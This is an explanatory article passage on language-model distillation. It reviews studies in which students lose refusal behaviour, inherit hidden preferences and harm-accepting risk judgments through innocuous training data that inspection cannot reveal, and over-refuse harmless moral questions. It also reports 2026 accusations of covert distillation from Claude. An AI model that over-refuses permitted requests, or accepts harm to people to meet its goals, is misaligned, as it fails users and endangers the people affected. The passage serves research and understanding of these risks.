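DeepSeek also fine-tuned a fresh copy of its 671B base model on traces from a version of R1 that had been through only the first round of reinforcement learning. The version that supplied the traces scored 74.0 on AIME and 70.7 on GPQA, and the new copy scored 78.1 and 71.2. A student with its teacher's base model therefore reached the teacher's level, while a 1.5B student trained on the same kind of demonstrations got less than 40% of the way.

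The Berkeley group's most serious caveat was that they used no reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek tested how much that matters for reasoning. It ran more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen 2.5 32B without distillation. The resulting model scored 47.0 on AIME and 55.0 on GPQA, while the same base model scored 72.6 and 62.1 after plain SFT on R1's traces. SFT was enough for the student, but DeepSeek could produce the traces only because it had first trained a larger model with reinforcement learning.

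### How much data a student needs

A large student model turned out to need far fewer than four billion tokens. Muennighoff's group collected 59,029 questions and had a Google reasoning model write a trace for each. They dropped questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then picked 1,000 of the rest from 50 subject areas, favoring long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B on these took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

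| Training data for Qwen 2.5 32B | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 49.0 |
| 1,000 random traces | 36.7 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 traces, varied subjects only | 26.7 | 54.6 |
| 1,000 selected traces | 50.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 traces | 53.3 | 58.1 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and the group's 95% interval for the difference between 59,000 traces and 1,000 selected ones runs from −13 to +20. Selection clearly beat variety alone on AIME, but the results in the table are too imprecise to show smaller differences.

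The group also tried making the finished model think longer. Whenever it was about to stop, they deleted the marker that ends the reasoning and inserted the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", and after the insertion it recounted and found three. Repeated insertions raised its AIME score from 50.0 to 56.7. Longer output alone doesn't explain the student's advantage, because the original Qwen model still scored lower than the student when the group let it answer each question up to 64 times and took a majority vote.

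Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already exposed the base model to large amounts of reasoning, which fine-tuning "activates". Zhou and colleagues had made nearly the same argument about LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations.

If that is right, a smaller model should have less to activate and should need more data, and the results roughly fit this. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen 2.5 32B on a public set of 17,000 R1 traces, and its AIME score rose from 16.7 to 56.7. (Muennighoff's starting score for the same model was 10 points higher, a difference of three problems.) A 7B model trained on the same public set scored 14.3, while the 7B chat model that Guha's group started from scored 15.0.

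The 7B student improved with more data, unlike LLaMA 13B, whose curves were flat in the Berkeley experiment. Across four generations of their dataset, Guha's group raised the student's AIME score from 14.3 with 17,000 demonstrations to 29.3 with 114,000, 60.7 with about a million and 69.0 with 1.2 million. The recipe also changed between generations, but in a separate experiment with a fixed recipe, scores rose fairly steadily from 316 demonstrations to 31,600.

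Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out which choices matter, mostly by training the 7B model on 31,600 demonstrations at a time and averaging its scores on eight tests of maths, code and science. The source of the questions mattered most. The best source of code questions gave an average of 38.8 and the worst 21.6. Mixing sixteen sources gave 36.4, compared with 41.3 for the best two. Keeping the hardest questions, or those that a model answered at greatest length, also helped.

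Removing wrong answers did not help. The student averaged 40.0 after a GPT model filtered the maths traces, compared with 41.6 when the group discarded the same number at random. Muennighoff's selected set is consistent with this, since a model judge marked only 53.6% of its traces correct.

### The working, the wording and the numbers

It seems odd that wrong answers should do so little harm. Li's group looked for the reason by damaging traces in controlled ways. They started from 4,618 correct traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and trained a separate copy of Qwen 2.5 32B on each damaged version. The table gives the average over four maths tests. (The paper prints 56.7 for the untrained model, but its four scores average 54.2.)

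| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2 |
| Intact, correct answers | 66.3 |
| Intact, wrong answers | 63.1 |
| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Sentences with "wait", "but" and similar words removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| Extra steps inserted throughout | 44.5 |
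| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5 |

A student model could learn from reasoning traces in which most of the arithmetic was nonsense, but gained almost nothing from traces with correct steps in the wrong order. It could presumably do arithmetic already. It had not learned to try an approach, check it and go back, and only the order of the steps shows how to do that.

The last row is the most direct test of whether the working matters. The teacher and questions were the same, and the student saw the final solution with its step-by-step explanation, but not the exploratory reasoning. It ended 17 points below the student that saw everything and nearly 5 points below where it had started. Some of that fall may come from the format, since an empty reasoning section teaches the student to skip reasoning. Orca's students gained from tidy explanations, but they started from a 2023 base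 model, while Qwen 2.5's chat version already wrote out its steps.

Li's group also found a problem similar to the one seen in 2023, when models copied style without substance. When they deleted 67% of the reasoning steps from the training examples, the student used words like "wait" 45 times as often as before training, and its answers became nine times as long. Its average score was 53.5, no better than before training.

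The tolerance for errors has limits. Training on solutions with random digits throughout ruined performance, and Chandra's small student model, described earlier, lost most of its accuracy when the solutions contained invented formulas. Li's result comes from a 32B model that had already learned the mathematics, so a weak base model may not tolerate wrong numbers as well.

Li, Cao and colleagues trained a model on 7,000 of QwQ's reasoning traces, and its average score over five tests rose from 53.1 to 62.7, against 63.2 for QwQ itself. Using LoRA to update fewer than 5% of the parameters gave about the same scores as full fine-tuning. Ghosh's group had found that LoRA hardly changes what a model knows, so the gain probably didn't require new knowledge. The student and teacher are the same size and come from the same company, so they probably already knew much the same things.

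### Choosing a teacher

A stronger model is not always a better teacher. Guha's group compared three candidate teachers by having each answer the same questions. Students that learned from QwQ-32B, the successor of QwQ-32B-Preview, did better on average than those that learned from DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 itself had outscored QwQ-32B by 8 points on GPQA, 9 on a coding benchmark and 23 on an engineering entrance exam.

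| Teacher | Student's average after code questions | Student's average after maths questions |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3 | 41.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 29.0 | 30.6 |

The smallest teacher was by far the worst, so being weaker doesn't by itself make a teacher better. QwQ and the student both come from Alibaba, and familiar wording may have helped, as the Adelaide group found with Mistral. The experiment doesn't separate that effect from other differences between the teachers. Lambert reports that the developers of OpenThoughts and of the open model family OLMo have also struggled to update their recipes to use the strongest models, and that the best teacher is often "a smaller, surprising model".

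The right kind of trace also depends on the student model. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) describes work in which models with 3 billion parameters or fewer didn't consistently benefit from long traces and did better with shorter ones. Mitra's group had made a similar argument for Orca 2.

### Letting the student write

In all of these experiments on reasoning traces, the student learns from text that the teacher wrote. At test time it has to continue its own text, including its own mistakes, which the training never showed it. On-policy distillation, which Shenfeld's group used to reduce forgetting, addresses this because the student writes the answer and the teacher assesses every token of it. A common form of the loss is

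$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} \log \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}\right] = \mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta \,\|\, q\right)$$

where *q* is now the teacher's probability. If the student gives a token probability 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, that token adds 3.9 to the loss. If they agree, it adds nothing. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole solution, so a student with 5,000 tokens of working gets far more feedback this way.

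Alibaba compared ordinary and on-policy distillation for its Qwen 3 models in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Ordinary distillation reached 55.0% on AIME 2024 and on-policy distillation reached 74.4%, according to *What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* (2026). Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation used about a tenth of the chip-hours of reinforcement learning and gave better results. The loss above requires the teacher's probabilities, which the 2023 imitators of ChatGPT couldn't obtain.

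On-policy training does not give the student facts it lacks. In the earlier birthplace example, 40 of the 100 people were born in Leeds, 30 in Lyon, 20 in Lima and 10 in Osaka. Suppose the teacher gives each person's true city probability 0.96, and gives each of the other three cities and "I don't know" 0.01. After ordinary distillation, a student that can't tell the people apart says "I don't know" 1% of the time. The on-policy loss is lowest when the student's probabilities are proportional to the geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities across the 100 people, which raises this to only about 7%. The student then names Leeds 41% of the time, Lyon 26%, Lima 16% and Osaka 10%, so it is right about 28% of the time, compared with about 30% after ordinary distillation.

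By 2026, many developers had avoided this problem by choosing teachers that know about as much as the student. Hugging Face describes how the developers of DeepSeek-V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra used reinforcement learning to train several copies of one model, each in its own field such as maths or code, then combined the copies' skills in a single student through on-policy distillation. The teachers usually have the same size and base model as the student, so they differ from it far more in skill than in knowledge.

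### Tasks far from the training data

*What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* argues that a student that has only memorized solution patterns should do badly outside its training subject. Its main evidence is a 2025 study, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, in which models trained by reinforcement learning improved by 3.5% to 11% on unfamiliar versions of the tasks, while models trained by SFT got worse by up to 79.5%. However, that study compared SFT and reinforcement learning in general, and its demonstrations were not long reasoning traces.

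Guha's results for traces look quite different. In each experiment, the group trained the 7B student on questions from one subject and tested it on all three. The before-training scores below are averages of the group's figures for the untrained model.

| Training questions, answered by QwQ-32B | Maths tests | Science tests | Coding tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | 29.3 | 17.3 |
| Maths only | 71.6 | 53.2 | 10.9 |
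| Code only | 58.7 | 44.6 | 29.5 |

After training only on maths, the student gained 24 points in science. Training on code raised its maths score by 12 points. One of the two science tests, the engineering entrance exam, includes mathematics, which makes part of the transfer less surprising. Transfer also wasn't universal, since training on maths traces lowered the coding score. Still, memorizing solutions to maths problems would not have improved the student's science score this much.

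Transfer was weaker on tasks that need specialist knowledge. The same 2026 survey describes a June 2025 study in which a model distilled from R1 scored 14.7% lower on medical tasks than the Qwen base model. Guha's group also tested eight small reasoning models on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions by specialists in many fields. None of the eight beat the untrained 7B model, which scored 12.7%. The group's best student, which had gained 54 points on AIME, scored 10.2%. Scores this low are partly noise, so the cautious interpretation is that the training made no difference.

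### Factual recall

SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short questions about obscure facts, measures recall more directly. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 30.1%, but it reported only maths, science and coding results for R1's students. The clearest figures for a small reasoning model are those Guo and colleagues give for OpenAI's o1-mini.

| Model | AIME 2024 | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 38.2 |
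| o1-mini | 63.6 | 7.0 |
| o1 | 79.2 | 47.0 |

o1-mini scored four fifths as high as o1 in competition maths but only about a seventh as high on factual questions. OpenAI hasn't published how it made o1-mini, so this is only indirect evidence about distillation. Epoch AI treats OpenAI's mini models as distilled from larger ones and notes that they often do worse on tasks that need a lot of recall.

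Reasoning can help a model retrieve facts it already holds by bringing up related ones first, but it also gives the model more chances to invent facts. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) sampled 100 reasoning traces per question and used a model with web search to check the facts in each. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, 41.4% of the traces without invented facts ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one. Some of the gap probably exists because hard questions lead to more invented facts, but a gap remained among traces for the same question.

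A distilled student seems especially vulnerable to this. Its training text shows a better-informed model recalling one fact after another, and Gao's argument about guessing applies to each of them. DeepSeek's set included about 178,000 general demonstrations, some of them factual questions, averaging 1,420 tokens. Alpaca's answers were about a twentieth as long, so they gave a student far fewer chances to learn to make things up. The published benchmark scores don't show whether R1's students invent more than their base models do.

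The Berkeley group were right that a teacher's facts are hard to pass on and that a student's base model limits it, and the 1.5B and 671B students show that limit more clearly than the group's own three base models did. They were wrong, at least about problem solving, to expect that a weak student would need data on roughly the scale of pretraining to gain its teacher's general ability. DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens are about 0.4% of what Meta used to pretrain LLaMA 13B, and 1,000 well-chosen traces produced much of the gain in a 32B student. Mitra's group recommended using small reasoning models on material supplied in the prompt, or in narrow fields, where the model doesn't have to remember the facts.

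## Which other traits pass from teacher to student

Besides a teacher's tone, layout and problem-solving, a student can pick up when to refuse a request, what to prefer and how much risk to accept, sometimes from text that mentions none of these. Imitation can therefore pass on the effects of safety training with little extra work, but also bad habits that nobody sees in the data.

### Refusals and toxic text

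OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to avoid toxic output and decline questionable requests. Gudibande and colleagues tested whether models trained to imitate ChatGPT had learned this behaviour. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that can lead a model to write toxic continuations, and scored the results with an automatic toxicity scorer. The models became less toxic as they were trained on more ChatGPT output, because they learned to abstain as ChatGPT does. The group saw this as a reason to replace paid human demonstrations with imitation when the base model is strong. They didn't train a model on human safety demonstrations, so they couldn't tell whether those work better than ChatGPT's output.

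A student can copy only the caution in its training data. In the earlier comparison of datasets, LLaMA 13B was far more toxic after training on Alpaca's data than after training on GPT-4's answers to the same instructions. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) describes a Llama 3 8B model fine-tuned to imitate Meditron-7B, a medical model. On 50 harmful medical prompts, the imitator gave 43 unsafe answers, compared with 33 from its teacher and 23 from the original Llama.

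The Berkeley student models started as base models, with no refusal behavior to lose. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) started with small chat models that already refused harmful requests. They trained these models on the harmless, human-written Dolly data, using either plain SFT or a loss that also used the probabilities of a larger model from the same family. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on two tests.

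| Student | Test | Before training | SFT on human answers | Human answers and teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 |

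Training on human-written answers weakened refusals in every row, and training on the teacher's outputs weakened them clearly more in only two. Much of the effect also depended on formatting. Without the markers that normally separate the user's turns from the assistant's, Gemma's SORRY-Bench figure rose only to 19.2.

Students can also learn to refuse harmless questions. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from a reasoning teacher refused 32% of harmless moral questions on average, compared with 0.5% for ordinary chat models.

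### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's preference from data unrelated to that preference, and called this subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026).

1. They gave a chat model a hidden instruction such as "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." This made it the teacher.
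2. The teacher continued number sequences with up to ten more whole numbers between 0 and 999. The group collected 30,000 continuations.
3. A script discarded anything that wasn't a correctly formatted list of numbers, and the group kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same chat model on those lists, without the hidden instruction, and asked it to name its favourite animal. A control student trained on numbers from the model without the instruction.

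*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that students of the owl teacher in the original study chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Van der Weijden and colleagues found the effect in Qwen 2.5 7B and extended it to people. Their control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers about politicians, compared with about 78% for the student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Trump.

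The effect varies by animal and by model, though. After training on numbers from teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers, Qwen named those animals less often than the control did. Gemma 3 4B showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Ministral 8B showed almost none. Inspecting the numbers would not have revealed the bias, since a simple classifier trained to tell a biased teacher's sequences from the control's scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing.

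Traits can pass through paraphrased text as well as numbers. Gisler and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase sentences under a hidden instruction to love an animal, and used a second model to discard paraphrases that changed the meaning. Students trained on the dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases chose dolphins 19 points more often than the control, and 18 points more often even when every original sentence insulted dolphins. The corresponding gains for eagles were 11 and 13 points, and there was no significant effect for owls.

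Skills can pass this way too. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher that was fine-tuned to count letters in strings of words and then answered unrelated Alpaca instructions. Training a student on those answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%, nearly halfway to the teacher's 95.2%. The student could already count letters a little, so this fits the view that fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities a model already has.

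Harmful traits can pass to students in the same way. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) made two teachers less likely to refuse harmful requests, and students trained on those teachers' answers to harmless questions picked up part of the change. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that a student agent picked up a teacher's preference for an unsafe action from records of safe tasks, even after strict keyword filtering.

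### Why a shared base model matters

Cloud's group offered an explanation based on teacher and student starting from the same parameters. Suppose both start at *θ₀*, and some training has moved the teacher by a small amount *δ*, which gave it the trait. As shown earlier, SFT on a writer's text pulls the student's probabilities toward the writer's. For small changes, one average training step of size *η* moves the student by approximately

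$$\Delta\theta = \eta F \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta\theta = \eta\,\delta^{\top} F \delta \ge 0$$

*F* is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much each change in the parameters alters the model's predictions on the training prompts. The product on the right can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. If the student started from different parameters, *δ* would be a change to a different network, and the argument would give no reason to expect the trait to pass.

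This covers a teacher changed by training, but in the owl experiment the teacher differed from the student only by a hidden instruction. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that such an instruction acts much like adding one fixed vector to the model's internal activations, and that fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers installs a similar vector in the student. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the effect on the student nearly disappeared. For some animals, such as raccoons and giraffes, the vector could not change the model's stated favourite, and students did not pick up the preference either. Different models represent the same concept with different vectors, which would explain why the trait rarely passes from one to another.

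Cloud's group found no transfer between independently initialized models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) looked harder for it in small research models and found a weak effect. They counted the runs in which a student favoured the target animal more than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (points) |
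|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, which differ in architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

On-policy distillation was less selective, passing a preference for bears between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This is partly because the teacher's probabilities include those for animal words, even at points in a text where no animal appears. Removing those words from the loss sharply reduced the transfer.

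Researchers disagree about how much of this would occur outside the laboratory. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all of the parameters. The effect also depended on the surrounding text. One student named wolves 50% of the time under the system prompt from training, but 13% of the time with an empty one, close to the 9% baseline. Tang and colleagues did get transfer with full fine-tuning, though in a model with only 160 million parameters.

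### The Imprinting study

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained students from other model families on correct worked answers to science and mathematics questions, which is much closer to ordinary distillation than training on number sequences.

They trained two copies of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, with opposite endings for each copy. In one scenario, where a change carries a 2% chance of injury, the harm-avoiding teacher learned to hold the change until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting teacher learned to treat 2% as low enough to proceed. They then tested the models on ManagerBench, where a model running an operation chooses between its goal and people's safety. The harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 24.9% of cases, the unaltered model in 50.6% and the harm-avoiding teacher in 56.3%. All three scored within half a point of each other on MMLU-Pro, a harder version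 of MMLU.

All the teachers then answered the same questions, drawn from a pool of 16,364. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every teacher had answered correctly at least once, along with one correct answer per teacher. Each student trained on one teacher's answers. The questions included no harmful requests, and the answers included no refusals.

| Student | MMLU-Pro science, before | MMLU-Pro science, after | Harm avoidance, before | After harm-accepting teacher | After unaltered teacher | After harm-avoiding teacher |
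|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.5 | 54.8–57.9 | 35.3 | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Ministral 8B | 38.6 | 44.5–46.9 | 14.0 | 18.9 | 25.1 | 34.2 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 60.2 | 62.3–64.2 | 24.1 | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

Each student gained about as much in science from any of the three teachers, with gains of 2 to 21 points depending on the student. But the students' willingness to accept harm to people differed by 15 to 28 points depending on the teacher. Repeating the experiment with other random seeds gave smaller gaps for two of the students, averaging 23 points for Qwen and 20 for Granite. In one test case, a delivery system could halve its delivery times at a 5% risk of minor injuries to pedestrians. Two Granite students listed much the same benefits and drawbacks, but one accepted the risk and the other refused it.

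The effect was narrower than a general change in safety. On HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test refusals, the students did not rank consistently by teacher. The effect was weaker when Tang and Yen repeated the experiments with altered copies of a Mistral model as teachers, and it was almost absent in Granite.

The results from the unaltered teachers may matter more for ordinary training, because nobody had planted anything in those models. Qwen 2.5 7B avoided harm in 35.3% of cases before training, 45.6% after learning from the unaltered Qwen3 and 26.6% after learning from the unaltered Mistral. The choice of teacher therefore made a 19-point difference. Copying doesn't explain all of it, because the Mistral teacher avoided harm in 36.8% of cases and its student moved away from that rate.

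Tang and Yen traced part of the planted difference to about 2% of the positions in the answers, where the two altered teachers would have written different next words. These were often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving these positions out of the loss cut the gap from 28 points to 20 in the Qwen student and from 23 to 10 in Granite, without significantly reducing accuracy. Later safety training with DPO made the students more cautious, but Qwen students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less often than students of the unaltered one (39% of cases against 52%).

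Having another model paraphrase the answers did not remove the gap either, and it added the paraphraser's own influence. When Ministral paraphrased the unaltered teacher's answers, the Qwen student ended up 15 points less harm-avoiding than before training, and when Granite paraphrased them, the student ended up 19 points more harm-avoiding. Human answers often work better once a model has reworded them, as described earlier, but the rewording may also add that model's habits.

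### Human habits and the choice of writer

Filtering for correct answers, format or suspicious words doesn't remove a teacher's habits from the data. None of these studies trained a comparable student on human answers, so they can't show that doing so would be safer. Habits also differ between human-written datasets, since LLaMA 13B was far more toxic after training on Dolly than after training on OpenAssistant.

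Human-written demonstrations probably have one advantage. A person shares no parameters with the student, so hidden transfer that depends on a shared starting point can't occur, and human habits can reach the student only through word choice and content. Forty contractors also have different habits, some of which cancel out, while a single teacher model's habits appear in every answer it writes. The role of the shared starting point also suggests that a company training a small model on its own larger model's output runs more risk of hidden transfer, when the two share a base model, than the Alpaca group did by training LLaMA on OpenAI's text.

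A teacher is easier to test than a group of writers, because a developer can ask it thousands of questions before using any of its answers. But its stated preferences don't fully predict what it passes on. Tang and colleagues gave a teacher a preference for bears by training it on documents that expressed one. When they moved those statements from the end of each document to the start, the teacher was about as biased, but its students picked up much less of the bias. A developer therefore has to test the student as well. Those tests have to cover more than refusals, since the Imprinting students could respond similarly to harmful requests and still make different decisions about risk.

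## Evidence from commercial models trained on rivals' outputs

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the teacher, the student and the data, so they could change one and keep the others fixed. Outsiders can't do that with a company's commercial models. They have to rely on accusations and denials, statements from a few developers, and benchmark scores for the finished models.

### The accusations of 2026

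In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI (the maker of Kimi), of collecting answers from its model Claude to train their own models. It attributed over 16 million exchanges to them in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In September it published much larger counts in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
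|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | – |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Most of the requests concerned coding, tool use, and reasoning. Anthropic traced them to particular companies mainly through request metadata, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting outputs, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

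Other American developers made similar complaints. OpenAI told a U.S. House committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected its models' outputs, according to the law and policy site Just Security.

In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai, and wrote that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. They also called DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the data taken from American models.

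The agencies' account of DeepSeek has a problem with dates. They list twelve American models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and the original R1 a month later, and at least eight of the twelve models came out after that. According to release dates compiled by Epoch AI, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, which is arguably later than mid-2025. DeepSeek could have used these models for later versions, such as V3.2 in December 2025. However, the $5.6 million figure comes from the original V3 report, and only the GPT-4 models on the list could be old enough to have affected it.

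None of the three companies accused in February had responded when TechInformed reported the story. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson responded to the September advisory by calling it "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms over it, according to Chen and Li (2026) in the state-run Global Times (*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In July, Beijing had already accused American companies of training on Chinese models (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*).

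### Contracts and open teachers

Neither side disputes that distillation is common. Anthropic calls it a legitimate method that leading laboratories use on their own models, but objects to companies doing it covertly and without permission. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Reuters, published by AsiaOne, 2026) notes that distillation is not illegal. Contracts are the main restriction on it. OpenAI's terms limit the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid this use without permission.

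Developers have seldom enforced these terms against small projects. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs* that academics and open-model builders worried a great deal about them in 2022 and 2023. He says the worry died down in 2024, and that no company had taken action against a smaller developer.

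A developer can avoid the question by using a teacher whose owner has released its parameters on terms that allow this use. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released a model called Inkling in July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company used data generated by open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in its final training phase. The company's own *Inkling Model Card* (2026) is vaguer. It describes the training data as public, bought from third parties, or "synthetically generated or augmented", and does not mention Kimi.

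An open teacher also has a technical advantage, because someone who runs Kimi on their own computers can read its full next-token probabilities and so use strict or on-policy distillation. If Moonshot trained K2.5 on Claude's answers, some of Claude's behavior may have reached an American competitor without that competitor breaking any agreement with Anthropic.

### What an exchange count measures

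An exchange is one request and one reply, and the number of exchanges has no fixed relation to the number of demonstrations a student sees. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, which used most of them to clean up text it had already collected. Zhipu also had Claude grade other models' answers and write tasks and tests. Alibaba had Claude help develop its software for training models. Lambert thinks most distillation is similar, in that a developer uses many tokens from a strong model to turn existing data into a few good training tokens.

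Estimates of the amount of text vary too. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gave 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax in February, about 35 to 90 times the set that DeepSeek used to train R1's students. At the same rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, more than Meta used to pretrain LLaMA 13B. But the three agencies describe "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which suggests closer to a thousand tokens per exchange. Much of the text in coding sessions is also repeated, since a program that works in many steps usually resends the earlier steps with each request.

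Developers' own papers are better evidence of what went into a model, though they cover much smaller projects. The Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and further trained Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese.

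A student model can benefit greatly from ten thousand examples, even though that is far fewer than 151 million exchanges. Muennighoff's group got much of the available gain in a 32B model from 1,000 selected traces. Anthropic states that distillation gave significant gains in its own research from fewer exchanges than these companies had collected, but it gives no figures. The number of exchanges is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect.

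### Traces of the teacher in the finished model

Another approach is to look for traces of a rival model in a commercial model's outputs. Some models have named a competitor when users asked what they were. Kimi K2.5, for example, sometimes identified itself as Claude unless a system prompt told it otherwise. Training on Claude's answers would explain this if some of those answers included the name. So would training on ordinary web text, which by 2026 contained many conversations with well-known chatbots. A base model predicting which assistant it is will favour names that are common in its training data.

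A user whose chatbot called itself Claude may also have been talking to Claude itself. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as their own models' work. It counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot in ten days. Anyone can rule out this explanation for an open model by running it themselves, but not for a model they can only reach through the company's website. A model that never names a competitor may still have been trained on that competitor's outputs, since a developer can remove the name from the data with a simple search.

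The relayed requests would also have been useful for training. Moonshot kept at least some of them, which gave it real people's questions paired with a stronger model's answers, the same kind of data Vicuna got from ShareGPT.

Safety behaviour is no clearer a sign of which model was the teacher. Anthropic argues that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A student does learn to refuse when its training data contains refusals, as in the Berkeley experiment, but a company that collects answers to coding tasks will collect few refusals. Some of Claude's safeguards are also separate programs that block requests, which a student can't learn from Claude's text.

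Thinking Machines Lab tested nine models, including Inkling, on two sets of harmful requests. On StrongREJECT, all nine scored at least 98%. On the adversarial part of FORTRESS, which is harder, Claude Fable 5 scored 96.0%, while models from companies accused of copying scored from 36.0% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) to 71.3% (GLM 5.2, from Z.ai). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65.2%, though, so low scores were not limited to the accused companies. Claude's caution also lowered its score on the harmless requests in FORTRESS to 55.1%, while every other model scored at least 90%.

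### The lag and the savings

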